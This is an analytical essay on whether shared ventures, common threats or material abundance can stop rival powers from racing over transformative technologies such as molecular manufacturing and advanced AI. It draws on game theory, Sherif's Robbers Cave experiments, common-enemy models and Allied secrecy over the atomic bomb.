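# Can common goals or shared threats prevent destructive competition over transformative technologies?

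## What is the hope, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power or the way of life of whole societies. Nuclear weapons did this in the 1940s. Later candidates include very advanced artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by positioning molecules under computer control. When two or more powers think they could get such a technology first, each has reason to hurry, hide its work and arm itself. Their competition becomes destructive when its harms or dangers leave all of them worse off than if they had all held back.

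Various writers on war and technology have hoped that destructive competition over a new technology could be prevented in one of three ways. Rivals might join in a shared venture, such as space exploration. They might unite against a common danger, such as environmental catastrophe. Or the technology might make every country so rich from its own resources that there was nothing left to fight over. People who hold one of these hopes often hold the others too, but each rests on a different belief about why rivals compete, so evidence for one may not support the others.

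### Two powers and one technology

Suppose two states are roughly equal in strength, and advisers in each report that a new technology is a few years off and that whoever has it first could dominate or disarm the other. Neither government wants a war, but a month spent on safety tests gives the rival a month to catch up or pull ahead, so each cuts its testing short. Each also keeps its results secret, so the other has to guess at its progress and tends to guess high. Generals on both sides begin to plan to use the technology early, because using it late may achieve nothing.

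*Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which promotes and studies nanotechnology, tells a story of this kind. Japanese researchers have built an assembler, a machine that makes things molecule by molecule, and they keep the details to themselves. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different design, and the Europeans, citing competitiveness, also keep their work loosely secret. A year later, the United States has its own assembler, built under a programme funded by the Department of Defense. Public life goes on much as before. Commercial rivalry and secrecy bring about an arms race that nobody in the story decided to start.

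The physicist Mark Gubrud gave the military reasoning in a paper archived by the Foresight Institute. He argued that nuclear explosives produced a stalemate, but that molecular manufacturing with self-replicating machines, or any system of arms production that advanced AI ran without human labour, would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to begin a full military build-up before the other did. Once both had armed, their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, where the first to strike would have the advantage. Gubrud thought the danger would be greatest when the technologies emerge, because one military revolution could follow another faster than anyone could adjust.

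That argument is about machines nobody has built, and it assumes that production capacity decides wars. Still, the pattern it describes does not depend on nanotechnology. Noema's *The New Planetary Nationalism* reports that major figures in Silicon Valley have adopted the view that beating China in AI should be a primary American aim. This view presents AI as a contest only one country can win.

### Molecular manufacturing and the nanofactory

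Much of the writing on abundance as a cure for war is based on a proposed machine called a nanofactory. Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, described the process it would use in a conversation written up by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015). Arrays of nanoscale devices would guide the motion of reactive molecules to turn cheap chemical feedstocks, made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, into a very wide range of high-performance products. The nanofactory would house these arrays and deliver finished goods, including more nanofactories, but neither the process nor the machine exists.

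A single molecular tool would be nearly useless. The website Nanotechnology Now estimates that it would need thousands of years to build something visible to the naked eye. The proposal therefore depends on very small tools that build more tools. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix 2005) argues that a tool shrunk tenfold in every direction has a thousandth of the mass and moves about ten times faster, so it can produce its own mass about ten thousand times faster (the rate scales as the inverse fourth power of size). A laboratory microscope that places atoms one at a time would need far longer than the age of the universe to produce its own weight. Phoenix estimates that a tool 100 nanometres across could do it in 100 seconds, though his own inputs give nearer ten. He adds that even 10,000 seconds would be fast enough to be worthwhile, since an inkjet printer takes about that long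 to print its weight in ink. He also reports a calculation that a complete nanofactory of deliberately primitive design might build another, perhaps one twice its size, in less than a day.

This last figure makes the race look so dangerous. If capacity doubles daily, ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a country ten days behind has about a thousandth of the leader's capacity. That ratio holds until one of them runs short of feedstock, power or cooling. People must still design and test weapons before that capacity can be used to make them. But a government that believed the calculation would treat a two-week lead as it now treats a lead of many years.

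It is unclear whether a nanofactory can be built. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), a summary of an earlier essay by Phoenix, reports his prediction that the technology would almost certainly arrive within three decades and perhaps within ten years. The ten years passed long ago. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a review by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found too little consensus on feasibility to judge how useful policy research would be, and little explicit academic attention to the subject. The nanofactory is most useful here as a limiting case. If a machine that made almost everything from local materials would not remove the reasons for racing, lesser kinds of abundance are unlikely to.

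### Why rivals race when restraint would suit them both

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses. Two chess players, for example, have nothing to bargain about. Most contests between states are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two countries may each want the larger share of a market but both want to avoid a war over it. A race for a dangerous technology is also mixed-motive, because an accident or a war could ruin the winner along with the loser.

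Some of what states want, however, is inherently zero-sum. These are positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. The clearest example is military superiority, which two rivals cannot both have over each other, even though both can be rich. How destructive a race becomes depends a good deal on how much of the prize is positional, and on how much of it the rivals believe is positional.

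Two states that want only safety can still end up arming against each other, because the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. This is called the security dilemma. If one government builds missile defences, its neighbour's missiles become a weaker deterrent, so the neighbour builds more of them. The first government sees the new missiles and concludes that it was right to worry. Both may be telling the truth about their intentions, but neither can check. The problem is worse when the same machine has peaceful and military uses. Mike Treder's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, written for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, stresses that molecular manufacturing would be as capable of making powerful weapons as benign products, so an inspector who found a nanofactory would learn very little about what its owner meant to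 do with it.

Game theory separates two situations that look alike from outside. In both, each side chooses to restrain itself or to race. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's payoff first and higher numbers better. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better to race whatever B does, and by symmetry so does B. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because a side certain that its rival will hold back can exploit that by racing.

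In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, one payoff has changed places with another:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name, the stag hunt, comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for each side, so a side will restrain itself if it expects the other to do the same, but it will still race if it expects a race. With these numbers, A should restrain itself if it thinks the chance of B's restraint is greater than one half. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, and which one the parties reach depends on what they believe about each other.

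The remedy depends on which dilemma a given race resembles. In a trust dilemma, friendlier relations, more information and a few successful joint projects could be enough, because they change what each side believes about the other. In a prisoner's dilemma they are not enough, and the payoffs themselves have to change. One well-known way out of the prisoner's dilemma is repetition, because parties who will meet many times can punish today's cheating tomorrow. A technology that gives its first owner a decisive lead undermines this solution, since the loser may have no way to punish anyone afterwards. Two states can also be in a trust dilemma while each believes the other has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. They will then race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that this belief was correct.

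### The three hopes as arguments

Set out with their premises showing, the hopes are easier to test. The case for a common venture runs like this:

1. Rivals race partly because ambition, money and talent have no better outlet, and partly because they have no practice in working together.
2. There is some aim, such as the settlement of space, that all of them want and none can reach alone.
3. Work towards that aim uses up resources that would have gone into the race, and it teaches the rivals to trust one another.
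4. Therefore rivals who adopt the aim will race less.

Social psychologists call this sort of aim a superordinate, or overarching, goal. The term goes back to Muzafer Sherif, who tested such goals on quarrelling groups of boys at a summer camp. Premise 3 needs the most scrutiny, because a state may regard a space programme as an addition to its weapons programme or a cover for it, and a great venture can itself become an object of rivalry. A writer in Noema observes that Elon Musk has tied his plans for Mars to a nationalist movement that resists planetary institutions.

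The case for a common danger has a similar shape, with fear in the place of ambition:

1. States attend first to the danger they think gravest.
2. Some shared threat endangers the rivals more than they endanger each other. It may come from nature, from the technology, or from a common enemy, that is, a hostile party with aims of its own.
3. The rivals can meet the threat only together, and they cannot do so while they race.
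4. Therefore each will give up racing in order to meet it.

The argument here depends heavily on premise 1, but a slow or uncertain danger may get less attention than a rival's army even when it is graver. Premise 3 can also fail if others will deal with the threat anyway, because a state can then leave the work to them and keep arming.

The case for local abundance goes by another road:

1. States arm and fight over scarce things such as land, energy, raw materials and markets.
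2. Nanofactories would let each country make nearly everything it needed from cheap materials at home.
3. Nothing a rival owned would then be worth the cost of taking it or of guarding against its loss.
4. Therefore there would be no reason to race.

Treder, writing for the IEET, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from premise 2, arguing that countries that no longer need to trade have less incentive to stay on good terms. The timing is also a problem, because abundance arrives only after somebody has built the machines, and the race is over who builds them first.

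A common venture changes what rivals want, a common danger changes what they fear, and abundance changes what there is to win. If the prisoner's dilemma above also includes a venture worth *v* points to each side, which succeeds only if both restrain themselves, the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 3 + *v* and the other payoffs stay the same. Once *v* is greater than 1, each side does best to restrain itself if the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. A side that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *p* should restrain itself when *p* is greater than 1/*v*. That threshold is one in two when *v* is 2 and one in five when *v* is 5. The same calculation applies to a danger that the two can avert only by joint restraint, with *v* as the harm each side avoids.

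A common goal may fail to prevent a race for two reasons. First, however large *v* becomes, racing is still the best reply to a rival who is certain to race, so the outcome in which both race remains stable. Second, if the rivals can pursue the venture and race at the same time, *v* is added to all four cells, and racing still yields one point more than restraint whatever the rival does. Both sides can therefore sincerely share a goal, and even achieve it, while still racing. The goal gives them a reason to hold back only if racing would make them lose it.

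Abundance would change different entries in the table, shrinking both the gain from racing alone and the loss from being left behind. If there were nothing to win or lose, racing would only waste resources, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abundance is therefore the most ambitious of the three hopes and the only one that could work without trust or good relations. It is also the most vulnerable to a single mistaken premise, that rivals are competing for material goods. If they are racing for security or rank, which depend on what the other side has, a technology that produces more goods would leave the payoffs roughly unchanged, or worsen them by producing weapons as easily as food.

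### Where the idea came from

The best-known early version of the common venture is the philosopher William James's "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910). James opposed war but thought pacifists underrated its attractions. He argued that soldiering gave people discipline, hardship and a cause, and that they would not give these up for mere comfort. He proposed conscripting the young into a campaign against nature, with years of hard work in places such as mines, fishing fleets and building sites. His diagnosis matches premise 1 of the argument from common ventures, but his remedy falls short of premise 2 because each nation could carry it out alone. It offered an outlet for martial feeling, but James left open whether it would make nations less afraid of one another.

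"Report from Iron Mountain" (1967) took the search for substitutes for war to a cold extreme. It was published as the leaked findings of a secret American panel on the dangers of peace, but the satirist Leonard Lewin later admitted that he had written it. The imaginary panel concludes that war holds economies and governments together, and that nobody should abolish it without a replacement. Its candidates include an enormous space programme with goals too remote ever to be met, and environmental pollution, which might in time frighten people as much as nuclear weapons do. A hoax is no evidence that these substitutes would work, but it does show an ambiguity in the hope, since the panel wants them in order to keep each society obedient and its economy busy, and cares little whether rival societies are reconciled. A government could achieve the panel's aims and still keep racing against other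 countries.

By the 1980s the shared threat had become the weapons themselves. "Breakthrough" (1988), a book by Soviet and Western scholars on how to get beyond war, has a part that applies Sherif's term to the superpowers and treats survival as their superordinate goal. On this view, neither could survive alone, so each had a stake in the other's safety. This went further than James or the satire, because the two sides had to share the goal and racing directly endangered it.

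Treder and Chris Phoenix applied the same worry to nanotechnology at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which they founded in the early 2000s. The Center drew up a research programme called "Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies". According to the abstract in *Nanotechnology*, an entry in MERLOT's catalogue of teaching materials, the studies have five sections, covering fundamental theory, technological capabilities, bootstrapping, products and policy. The abstract urges that they be carried out in parallel because "our understanding points to a crisis", but it does not present a common venture, danger or abundance as the way out. In IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder claimed only that the studies might take the world halfway to where it needed to go.

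The two founders, Treder and Phoenix, suggested a more conventional remedy than any of the three hopes. Their *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists a fast-moving arms race leading to global war among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, along with economic disruption and oppressive world government, and concludes that some form of international regulation might be required. This is a fair challenge to the hopes, because if regulation is needed anyway, a shared goal or threat may matter chiefly as a reason for rivals to accept it.

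### What would count as success

The hope succeeds only if rival powers race less over the technology itself. They can exchange scientists, sign declarations and like each other better while still racing to build the same weapon. Signs of less racing would include longer testing before use, smaller military programmes, fewer secrets about hazards, limits that outsiders can inspect, and war plans that no longer depend on moving first.

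A slowdown alone doesn't show that a shared goal or threat worked, because states also slow down when money runs short, when the engineering proves harder than they expected, or when one of them has clearly lost. A shared goal or threat deserves credit only if the rivals could have kept racing, had something to gain by it, and held back because of what they shared. The restraint also has to last through the months or years when the technology first begins to work and neither side knows how far ahead the other is, which is when Gubrud argues the temptation is strongest.

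## When do common goals reduce hostility between groups?

The case for a common venture rests partly on the belief that rivals who work together will learn to trust one another. Social psychologists have tested this belief on small groups, mostly of children or students. They found that joint work can make enemies friendlier within days, but only under certain conditions. Rival powers would find several of these hard to meet.

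### The Robbers Cave camp

In the summer of 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a camp for 22 boys at Robbers Cave, a state park in Oklahoma. Sherif hoped his camp experiments could be a microcosm of global relations, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The boys were eleven or twelve years old, healthy, Protestant and successful at school. They came from settled families of similar means and did not know one another. Sherif explained in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) that he wanted the boys to be this similar so that, if they came to hate each other, nobody could blame unhappy homes, differences of background or old quarrels.

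Researchers posing as camp staff put the boys in two groups of eleven and kept them apart at first. Each group camped, cooked and swam by itself, and soon had a leader, favourite songs, its own rules and a name, the Rattlers for one and the Eagles for the other. Two Eagles grew homesick and left, leaving nine in that group.

Then the staff announced a tournament. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) lists fifteen events, including baseball, tug-of-war and tent-pitching. The contest was zero-sum because only the winning group would get prizes: a trophy for the group, and a medal and a four-bladed knife for each member. The staff judged five of the events and used them to keep the scores close. They also arranged for the Eagles to win the last event, a treasure hunt, because they feared that this smaller group would fall apart if it lost.

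On the first day of competition, the Rattlers gave three cheers for the losers. That evening the Eagles, who had just lost a tug-of-war, burned the Rattlers' flag. The staff timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find its remains first, and a fistfight followed until the counsellors stepped in. Later there were raids on cabins. By the end of the tournament, each group wanted nothing more to do with the other.

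Before trying any joint task, the researchers tested whether bringing the boys together would be enough to reduce hostility. Seven times in two days they put both groups in the same place and withdrew, on occasions that included meals, a film and the setting off of firecrackers on the Fourth of July. Every time, the boys stayed with their own group. Several Rattlers dropped their pencils when one of them noticed that the brand was "Eagle", because the other group was called the Eagles. At one lunch the groups threw mashed potatoes at each other for about ten minutes, then promised to resume at supper. As Sherif and colleagues had predicted, contact alone did not reduce the hostility and, if anything, gave the boys more chances to express it.

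### Water, a film and a stalled truck

The researchers next introduced a series of superordinate goals. To create the first, they shut the valve on the camp's water tank, covered the valve with boulders and stuffed sacking into the outlet tap. They told the thirsty boys that finding the fault would take about 25 people. Four search parties, each made up only of Rattlers or only of Eagles, set out and met at the tank. The boys took turns trying to clear the tap with their knives, and Rattlers and Eagles gave each other advice. When the water ran, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had come without canteens.

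In an experiment by Sherif and colleagues, two groups of boys were throwing food again on the same evening that they had worked together on a shared task. The researchers therefore claimed only that a series of such tasks would have a cumulative effect in reducing hostility.

The next task was to pay for a film that both groups wanted to see. The boys agreed that each group would contribute $3.50 and the camp would cover the rest of the $15. Because the groups differed in size, each Eagle owed 39 cents and each Rattler 31, but the boys accepted this as fair. They were still thinking as two groups, and they divided the cost by group, as two governments might, rather than by person.

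On a trip to a lake, the truck meant to fetch lunch would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled together until the engine started. When the food came, the two groups argued about whether to cook separately. The Eagles' leader had already decided to cook separately, but hungry boys from both sides started cutting up the meat during the argument. Later the two groups swapped tent parts that the staff had deliberately mixed up.

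On the last evening, the Rattlers and Eagles entertained each other around a campfire. Most of them chose to go home on the same bus. When it stopped for refreshments, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for all twenty boys, though they knew it would have bought everything they wanted for themselves.

The staff asked the boys about their friends and dislikes, and had them rate each other's group, after the contests and again at the end of camp. Sherif and colleagues report these changes:

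| | Rattlers about Eagles: after contests | Rattlers about Eagles: end of camp | Eagles about Rattlers: after contests | Eagles about Rattlers: end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of friendship choices going to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Share of "most disliked" choices going to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
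| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |

The figure of 23 per cent for the Eagles' final count is doubtful, because 15 outside choices in 56 is 27 per cent. The direction of change is still clear, and the boys' behaviour matches what they told the staff. But most friendships were still within the groups, and the Eagles warmed less than the Rattlers did.

### The common enemy Sherif gave up

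Sherif already knew a quicker way to unite two hostile groups. After the experiment at his first camp, in 1949, the staff successfully calmed the boys by turning both groups against a common enemy from outside the camp. Sherif chose not to do this at Robbers Cave because, he argued, uniting some groups against others leads to larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run. The boys would stop fighting each other only because they had someone else to fight. Alliances between states raise the same problem.

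Robbers Cave also produced an unplanned example of a shared threat that brought the groups together without giving them a new enemy. At the lake, the Rattlers saw a water moccasin, a venomous snake, and got out of the water. They warned the Eagles when they arrived. All the boys stood on the pier discussing the snake for about fifteen minutes, then swam together somewhere else. The groups had already pulled the truck and shared a meal by then, so the snake can explain only a small part of their cooperation.

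The water shortage was a less clear test of common goals. The staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the water system in the past, so that nobody would blame the camp for the shortage. Some of the goodwill at the tank may therefore have come from sharing an imaginary enemy as well as a goal.

### When the joint effort fails

The staff at Robbers Cave made sure that every joint task succeeded. The water tank was three-quarters full and the truck was in working order. When the boys tired of trying to clear the blocked tap after 45 minutes, a counsellor finished the job with wrenches. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when former rivals attempt a joint task and fail.

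Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger studied that question in a 1977 laboratory experiment. Pairs of groups first competed, cooperated or worked independently. Each pair then worked together on new tasks, and the experimenters arranged for some pairs to succeed and others to fail. Groups that had competed and then failed together liked each other less afterwards. In the other five conditions, the groups liked each other more.

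Blame probably explains the exception. People with no grudge can put a failure down to bad luck or a hard problem, but recent opponents can easily blame each other, and the failure seems to confirm what they already thought. Worchel and Norvell (1980) found support for this in a later experiment, in which failure did not sour relations in the same way if the groups could blame poor working conditions instead.

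Ambitious joint projects are a risky way to reconcile great powers. Such projects often fail, and the countries that most need reconciling have a history of competition, so a failure such as a rocket exploding on the launch pad could leave them on worse terms than if they had never tried. They could start with something easier, and a run of small successes might well build trust. But a project that is nearly certain to succeed may be worth too little to either side to outweigh the gain from racing alone.

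McClendon and Eitzen found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they studied interracial basketball teams in the 1970s. White players had less hostile attitudes towards black people only on teams where the players depended heavily on each other and the team won often. The study can't establish that these conditions reduced hostility, since players who get on well may also win more. Black players' views of their white teammates were no warmer on winning teams.

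### Becoming one group

Sherif attributed the change in the boys to their need for each other. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, the psychologists who developed the common ingroup identity model from the late 1980s, looked instead at how people sort themselves into groups. Henri Tajfel had found that people tend to favour their own group even when an experimenter divides them on trivial grounds and gives them nothing to compete for. According to Gaertner and Dovidio, joint work reduces hostility when it leads members of both groups to see themselves as one larger group. They still favour their own group, but it now includes the former outsiders.

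In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues formed groups of three and then brought two groups together at a time. They encouraged some participants to see all six people as a single group and others to see them as separate individuals. Bias fell in both conditions. Participants who saw one group came to like the former outsiders more, while those who saw individuals came to like their former teammates less. Encouraging rivals to see themselves as one group therefore seems the better way to build goodwill between them.

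The boys at Robbers Cave partly came to see themselves as one group. A Rattler shouted, "We won the tug-of-war against the truck!" and an Eagle repeated it. But after a day on which the groups had mixed almost completely, the Rattlers called out "Goodbye, Eagles" as the truck dropped the others at their cabin. The old identities had survived alongside the new one. Gaertner and Dovidio allow for people to hold both kinds of identity at once. For states, this is the only realistic version, since no joint project is likely to make people stop identifying with their own country.

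Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel objected in 1999 that members of a subgroup tend to take their own qualities as the standard for the larger group, and then judge that the other subgroup falls short of it. They and their colleagues later found that German riders of different kinds of motorcycle each saw their own group as more typical of bikers. A shared identity can therefore give rivals something new to disagree about. Two powers might sincerely agree that they are developing a technology on behalf of humanity, while each assumes that humanity's values are roughly its own. Each would then have another reason to want to develop the technology first.

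### How far to trust the camps

The most obvious criticism of Robbers Cave is that the staff intervened so much. They fixed the scores, timed the discovery of the burned flag and staged the emergencies. The psychologist Michael Billig argued that the experimenters were a third group, the most powerful of the three. On his reading, Robbers Cave was a study of what happens to two weak groups when a strong one controls their food, prizes and information.

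The 1953 camp adds to the worry. Sherif and colleagues say briefly that they had to end it during the friction stage because the boys blamed the camp administration for their frustrations. Drawing on archives and interviews, Gina Perry reports in *The Lost Boys* (2018) that the boys had made friends before the staff divided them, and that they stayed on decent terms through the contests. In her account, the boys came to suspect the staff when the staff damaged their belongings to provoke a fight. Sherif then changed the design so that the two groups at Robbers Cave formed before they met.

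Perry's account weakens the claim that competition reliably turns groups into enemies. It also suggests that people who already know and like each other can compete without coming to hate each other. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) found something similar in a British scout troop whose members knew one another well. The scouts' patrols competed at camp without developing the hostility that Sherif had seen. In Beirut, Lutfy Diab assigned 18 boys to two groups, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the two groups rather than between Christians and Muslims.

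The study was also small. Twenty boys finished at Robbers Cave, and they formed only one pair of groups, which makes the study a single case of relations between groups. The report's statistical tests count friendship choices rather than boys, so they treat 99 choices by 11 Rattlers who had lived together for weeks as 99 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers also had no comparison pair that continued with ordinary contact for the rest of the camp. The contact trial lasted two days and the joint tasks came afterwards, so some of the improvement may have happened because tempers cooled with time.

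These criticisms leave much of the study's evidence intact. The staff were just as powerful during the contact trial, when hostility stayed high, so their presence alone can't have produced the later friendliness. They arranged the obstacles, but the boys thought of the rope, settled the film bill and invited each other's skits without being told to be friends. Critics know about most of the manipulations because the researchers described them in print. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* quotes the social psychologist Roger Brown, who in 1986 judged the study the most successful field experiment on conflict between groups. That seems generous for a study of one pair of groups, but the later laboratory work fits the narrower claim that a run of successful joint tasks can make hostile groups friendlier.

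### From a summer camp to rival states

Sherif wanted his results to matter for the Cold War. In *Creative Alternatives To A Deadly Showdown*, written in the 1960s, he proposed joint space projects, universities run by several nations and a universal declaration that human survival comes first. He conceded that reasoning from small groups of boys to powerful nations was a real problem, and left readers to judge it. He also saw that the camp goals had been unusually clear. The boys could feel their own thirst without experts to interpret it, while governments were still arguing over how many people a nuclear war would kill.

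Another advantage of the camps was an outside authority with more control than anyone has over two nuclear powers. Sherif's team chose the tasks and could guarantee that they would work. Its counsellors also broke up fights and controlled the water, the food and the only transport. This is hard to reconcile with Sherif's view that the camps resembled international life because no superior enforced rules between the groups.

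The timing also helped, because the tournament had ended and the Eagles had their knives before the joint tasks began. The researchers were repairing feelings left over from a finished contest, whereas rivals in a technology race would have to cooperate while still competing for the prize. The Robbers Cave experiment did not test whether the boys would have given up a chance at the knives to get the water back sooner, which would have been much closer to the choice that rivals in a race face.

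In the Robbers Cave experiment, the stakes were small and the tasks short. A boy who trusted the other group too soon risked being insulted or having food thrown at him. The boys restored the water in an afternoon and started the truck in minutes, so they saw the benefits of cooperating almost at once. A programme to settle space would take decades, and the leaders who accepted its costs would be out of office long before the benefits arrived.

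Finally, the boys had no weapons that could disarm or destroy the other group. Sherif says that the groups in his experiments hid their possessions and hoarded ammunition in case of attack. In one experiment, a boy of high standing went to the other group to make peace, but they drove him off with green apples, and his own group scolded him for trying. Hidden apples could spoil a truce, but a boy who misjudged his rivals could recover and try again. A government might get no second chance if it misjudged a rival's hidden programme, so it could keep racing even after its leaders had come to like and largely trust the people on the other side.

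## Do common enemies hold rivals together?

Sherif decided against using a common enemy to reconcile the boys at Robbers Cave, because he thought this would only move the fighting elsewhere. But governments regularly ally with states they distrust when both face something worse. A hostile army is a much more obvious danger than most threats that people have hoped would unite the world. If a common enemy can't make rivals suspend a race for a new weapon, a vaguer danger seems less likely to.

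### What outside conflict does to a group

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in "Conflict" (1908) that a fight with outsiders pulls a group together. Members drop quarrels they could tolerate in peacetime, power becomes more centralised, and the group becomes less tolerant of dissent. Simmel thought this unity could outlast the war, and that the French came to see themselves as one nation by fighting the English, as the Spanish did by fighting the Moors. But he knew of groups that united for a single fight and separated afterwards, and he warned that a complete victory could weaken the winner by removing the enemy that had held it together.

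The American sociologist Lewis Coser developed these claims in "The Functions of Social Conflict" (1956) and set out when they hold. A group's members must already have enough cohesion to think the group worth preserving, and they must see the threat as facing all of them. If either condition fails, an outside attack may break the group apart.

Rival powers usually fail the first condition, because each wants to preserve itself and cares little about preserving the pair. Coser thought that when parties have mainly practical interests in common, fighting a shared enemy produces a temporary coalition rather than a lasting group. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of later work, lists emotional bonds, stereotypes of outsiders and self-sacrifice among the effects of conflict between groups, but these are effects on people within one group. Wartime patriotism is good evidence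 for them, but it provides little evidence about whether a war will bind two governments to each other.

"The Origins of Alliances" (1987), by the international relations scholar Stephen Walt, offers a theory that fits governments better. Walt argued that states combine against whichever state seems most threatening, rather than whichever is strongest, as an older view held. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. This explains why Churchill, who had opposed Soviet communism from the start, promised Stalin help on the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. It also explains why Britain felt no need to combine with other states against the United States, which had far more industry than Germany but no apparent wish to attack.

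Walt's theory implies that the alliance will weaken once the enemy is beaten, because each member then looks for the next most threatening state, which may be its old partner. In 1945 the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, much of it in the middle of the continent, and Western governments did not know what Stalin would do with it. Leaders who expect this kind of threat after the war have a reason to prepare for it during the war, and an obvious way to prepare is to keep a decisive new weapon from their allies.

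### Leaving the fighting to the other side

Allies also have to decide how much each will contribute to the war. Defence against a common enemy is a public good, because a state that contributes less than its share still benefits when the enemy loses. Each ally is therefore tempted to let the others do the fighting, and suspects them of wanting to do the same.

Stalin had grounds for this suspicion. From 1941 he pressed Britain and the United States to open a second front in western Europe, but they did not land in Normandy until June 1944. By then the Red Army had done most of the fighting on land against Germany for three years. The delay does not prove bad faith, because Western commanders were short of landing craft and trained troops. But in June 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator, had said publicly that the United States should help whichever side was losing, Germany or the Soviet Union,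 so that they would kill as many of each other as possible, though he also said he did not want Hitler to win.

Economists have modelled when a common enemy overcomes this temptation. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021), a survey of the literature, defines a common-enemy effect as any increase in cooperation that comes from facing a shared opponent, which may be a person, a group or nature. One modelling paper, *Cooperation and the Common Enemy Effect*, compares defence against a natural threat with defence against an enemy. Against nature, a group's protection depends on the sum of its members' efforts, as when neighbours pile sandbags against a flood. An enemy can look for the weakest point, so protection depends on the smallest effort any member makes.

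A small example with two allies, A and B, shows the difference. Defending lowers an ally's payoff by 3 points. Against the flood, each ally that defends gives both allies 2 points of protection. Against the enemy, the allies each get 4 points if both defend, and none if either fails to. These numbers are illustrative, and the table gives A's payoff.

| | Both defend | Only A defends | Only B defends | Neither defends |
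|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flood** | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Enemy** | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

When the threat is a flood, A does better to do nothing whether or not B does the work, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the threat is an enemy, A gains nothing from B's effort unless A defends too, because the enemy will attack through A's undefended side. A therefore does best to defend if it expects B to defend, which makes the game a trust dilemma. A still needs a high level of trust, since with these numbers it should defend only if it thinks the chance that B will defend is greater than three in four.

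A later published version, *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), narrowed the claim. An intelligent attacker changes the outcome only if the allies set up their defences first, where the attacker can see them, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. Even then, the attacker makes joint defence more likely only for some values of the costs and benefits. *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022) studied an adversary that sabotages whoever contributes least. If the contributors' efforts depend on one another closely enough, this adversary can lock them into high effort and even leave them better off than they would be without it.

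The models give a clear reason why an enemy might unite people more effectively than a flood. But the players choose only how much to contribute to the common defence, and cannot secretly build a weapon to use against a partner after the war. An enemy could therefore eliminate free-riding without changing a technology race between the partners. Using natural dangers to unite people is also awkward because, according to *Cooperation and the Common Enemy Effect*, a well-meaning government might prefer not to tell the public that a threat is natural if people would cooperate more against an enemy.

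### The atomic secret

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were allied against Germany from 1941 until they defeated it in 1945. During those years the Americans and British developed the atomic bomb, and an arms race over nuclear weapons followed. The alliance is therefore the best historical test of whether a common enemy can lead rivals to govern a new technology together.

The British and Americans did share atomic work with each other, though not freely. Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. They promised not to pass atomic information to third parties without each other's consent, so neither could tell the Soviet Union on its own. According to a later summary published by the Office of the Historian, they would share information on large-scale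 plants with each other only under special arrangements approved by a joint committee.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile spying on its allies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British project, began giving information to Soviet intelligence in the second half of 1941, when the German army was advancing on Moscow. He continued after moving to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. Stalin had a small atomic programme under way by early 1943, when the outcome of the war was still uncertain.

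The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Anglo-American bomb project. He thought the bomb would lead to ruinous competition after the war unless the great powers agreed on controls, and that they would trust such an agreement more if they began discussing it while they were still allies. He tried to persuade Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet government about the project before they had a weapon ready to use. They could withhold the technical details until all three countries had agreed on safeguards. If the Soviet leaders found out afterwards, Bohr reasoned, they would take the secrecy as a sign that the weapon was meant for use against them.

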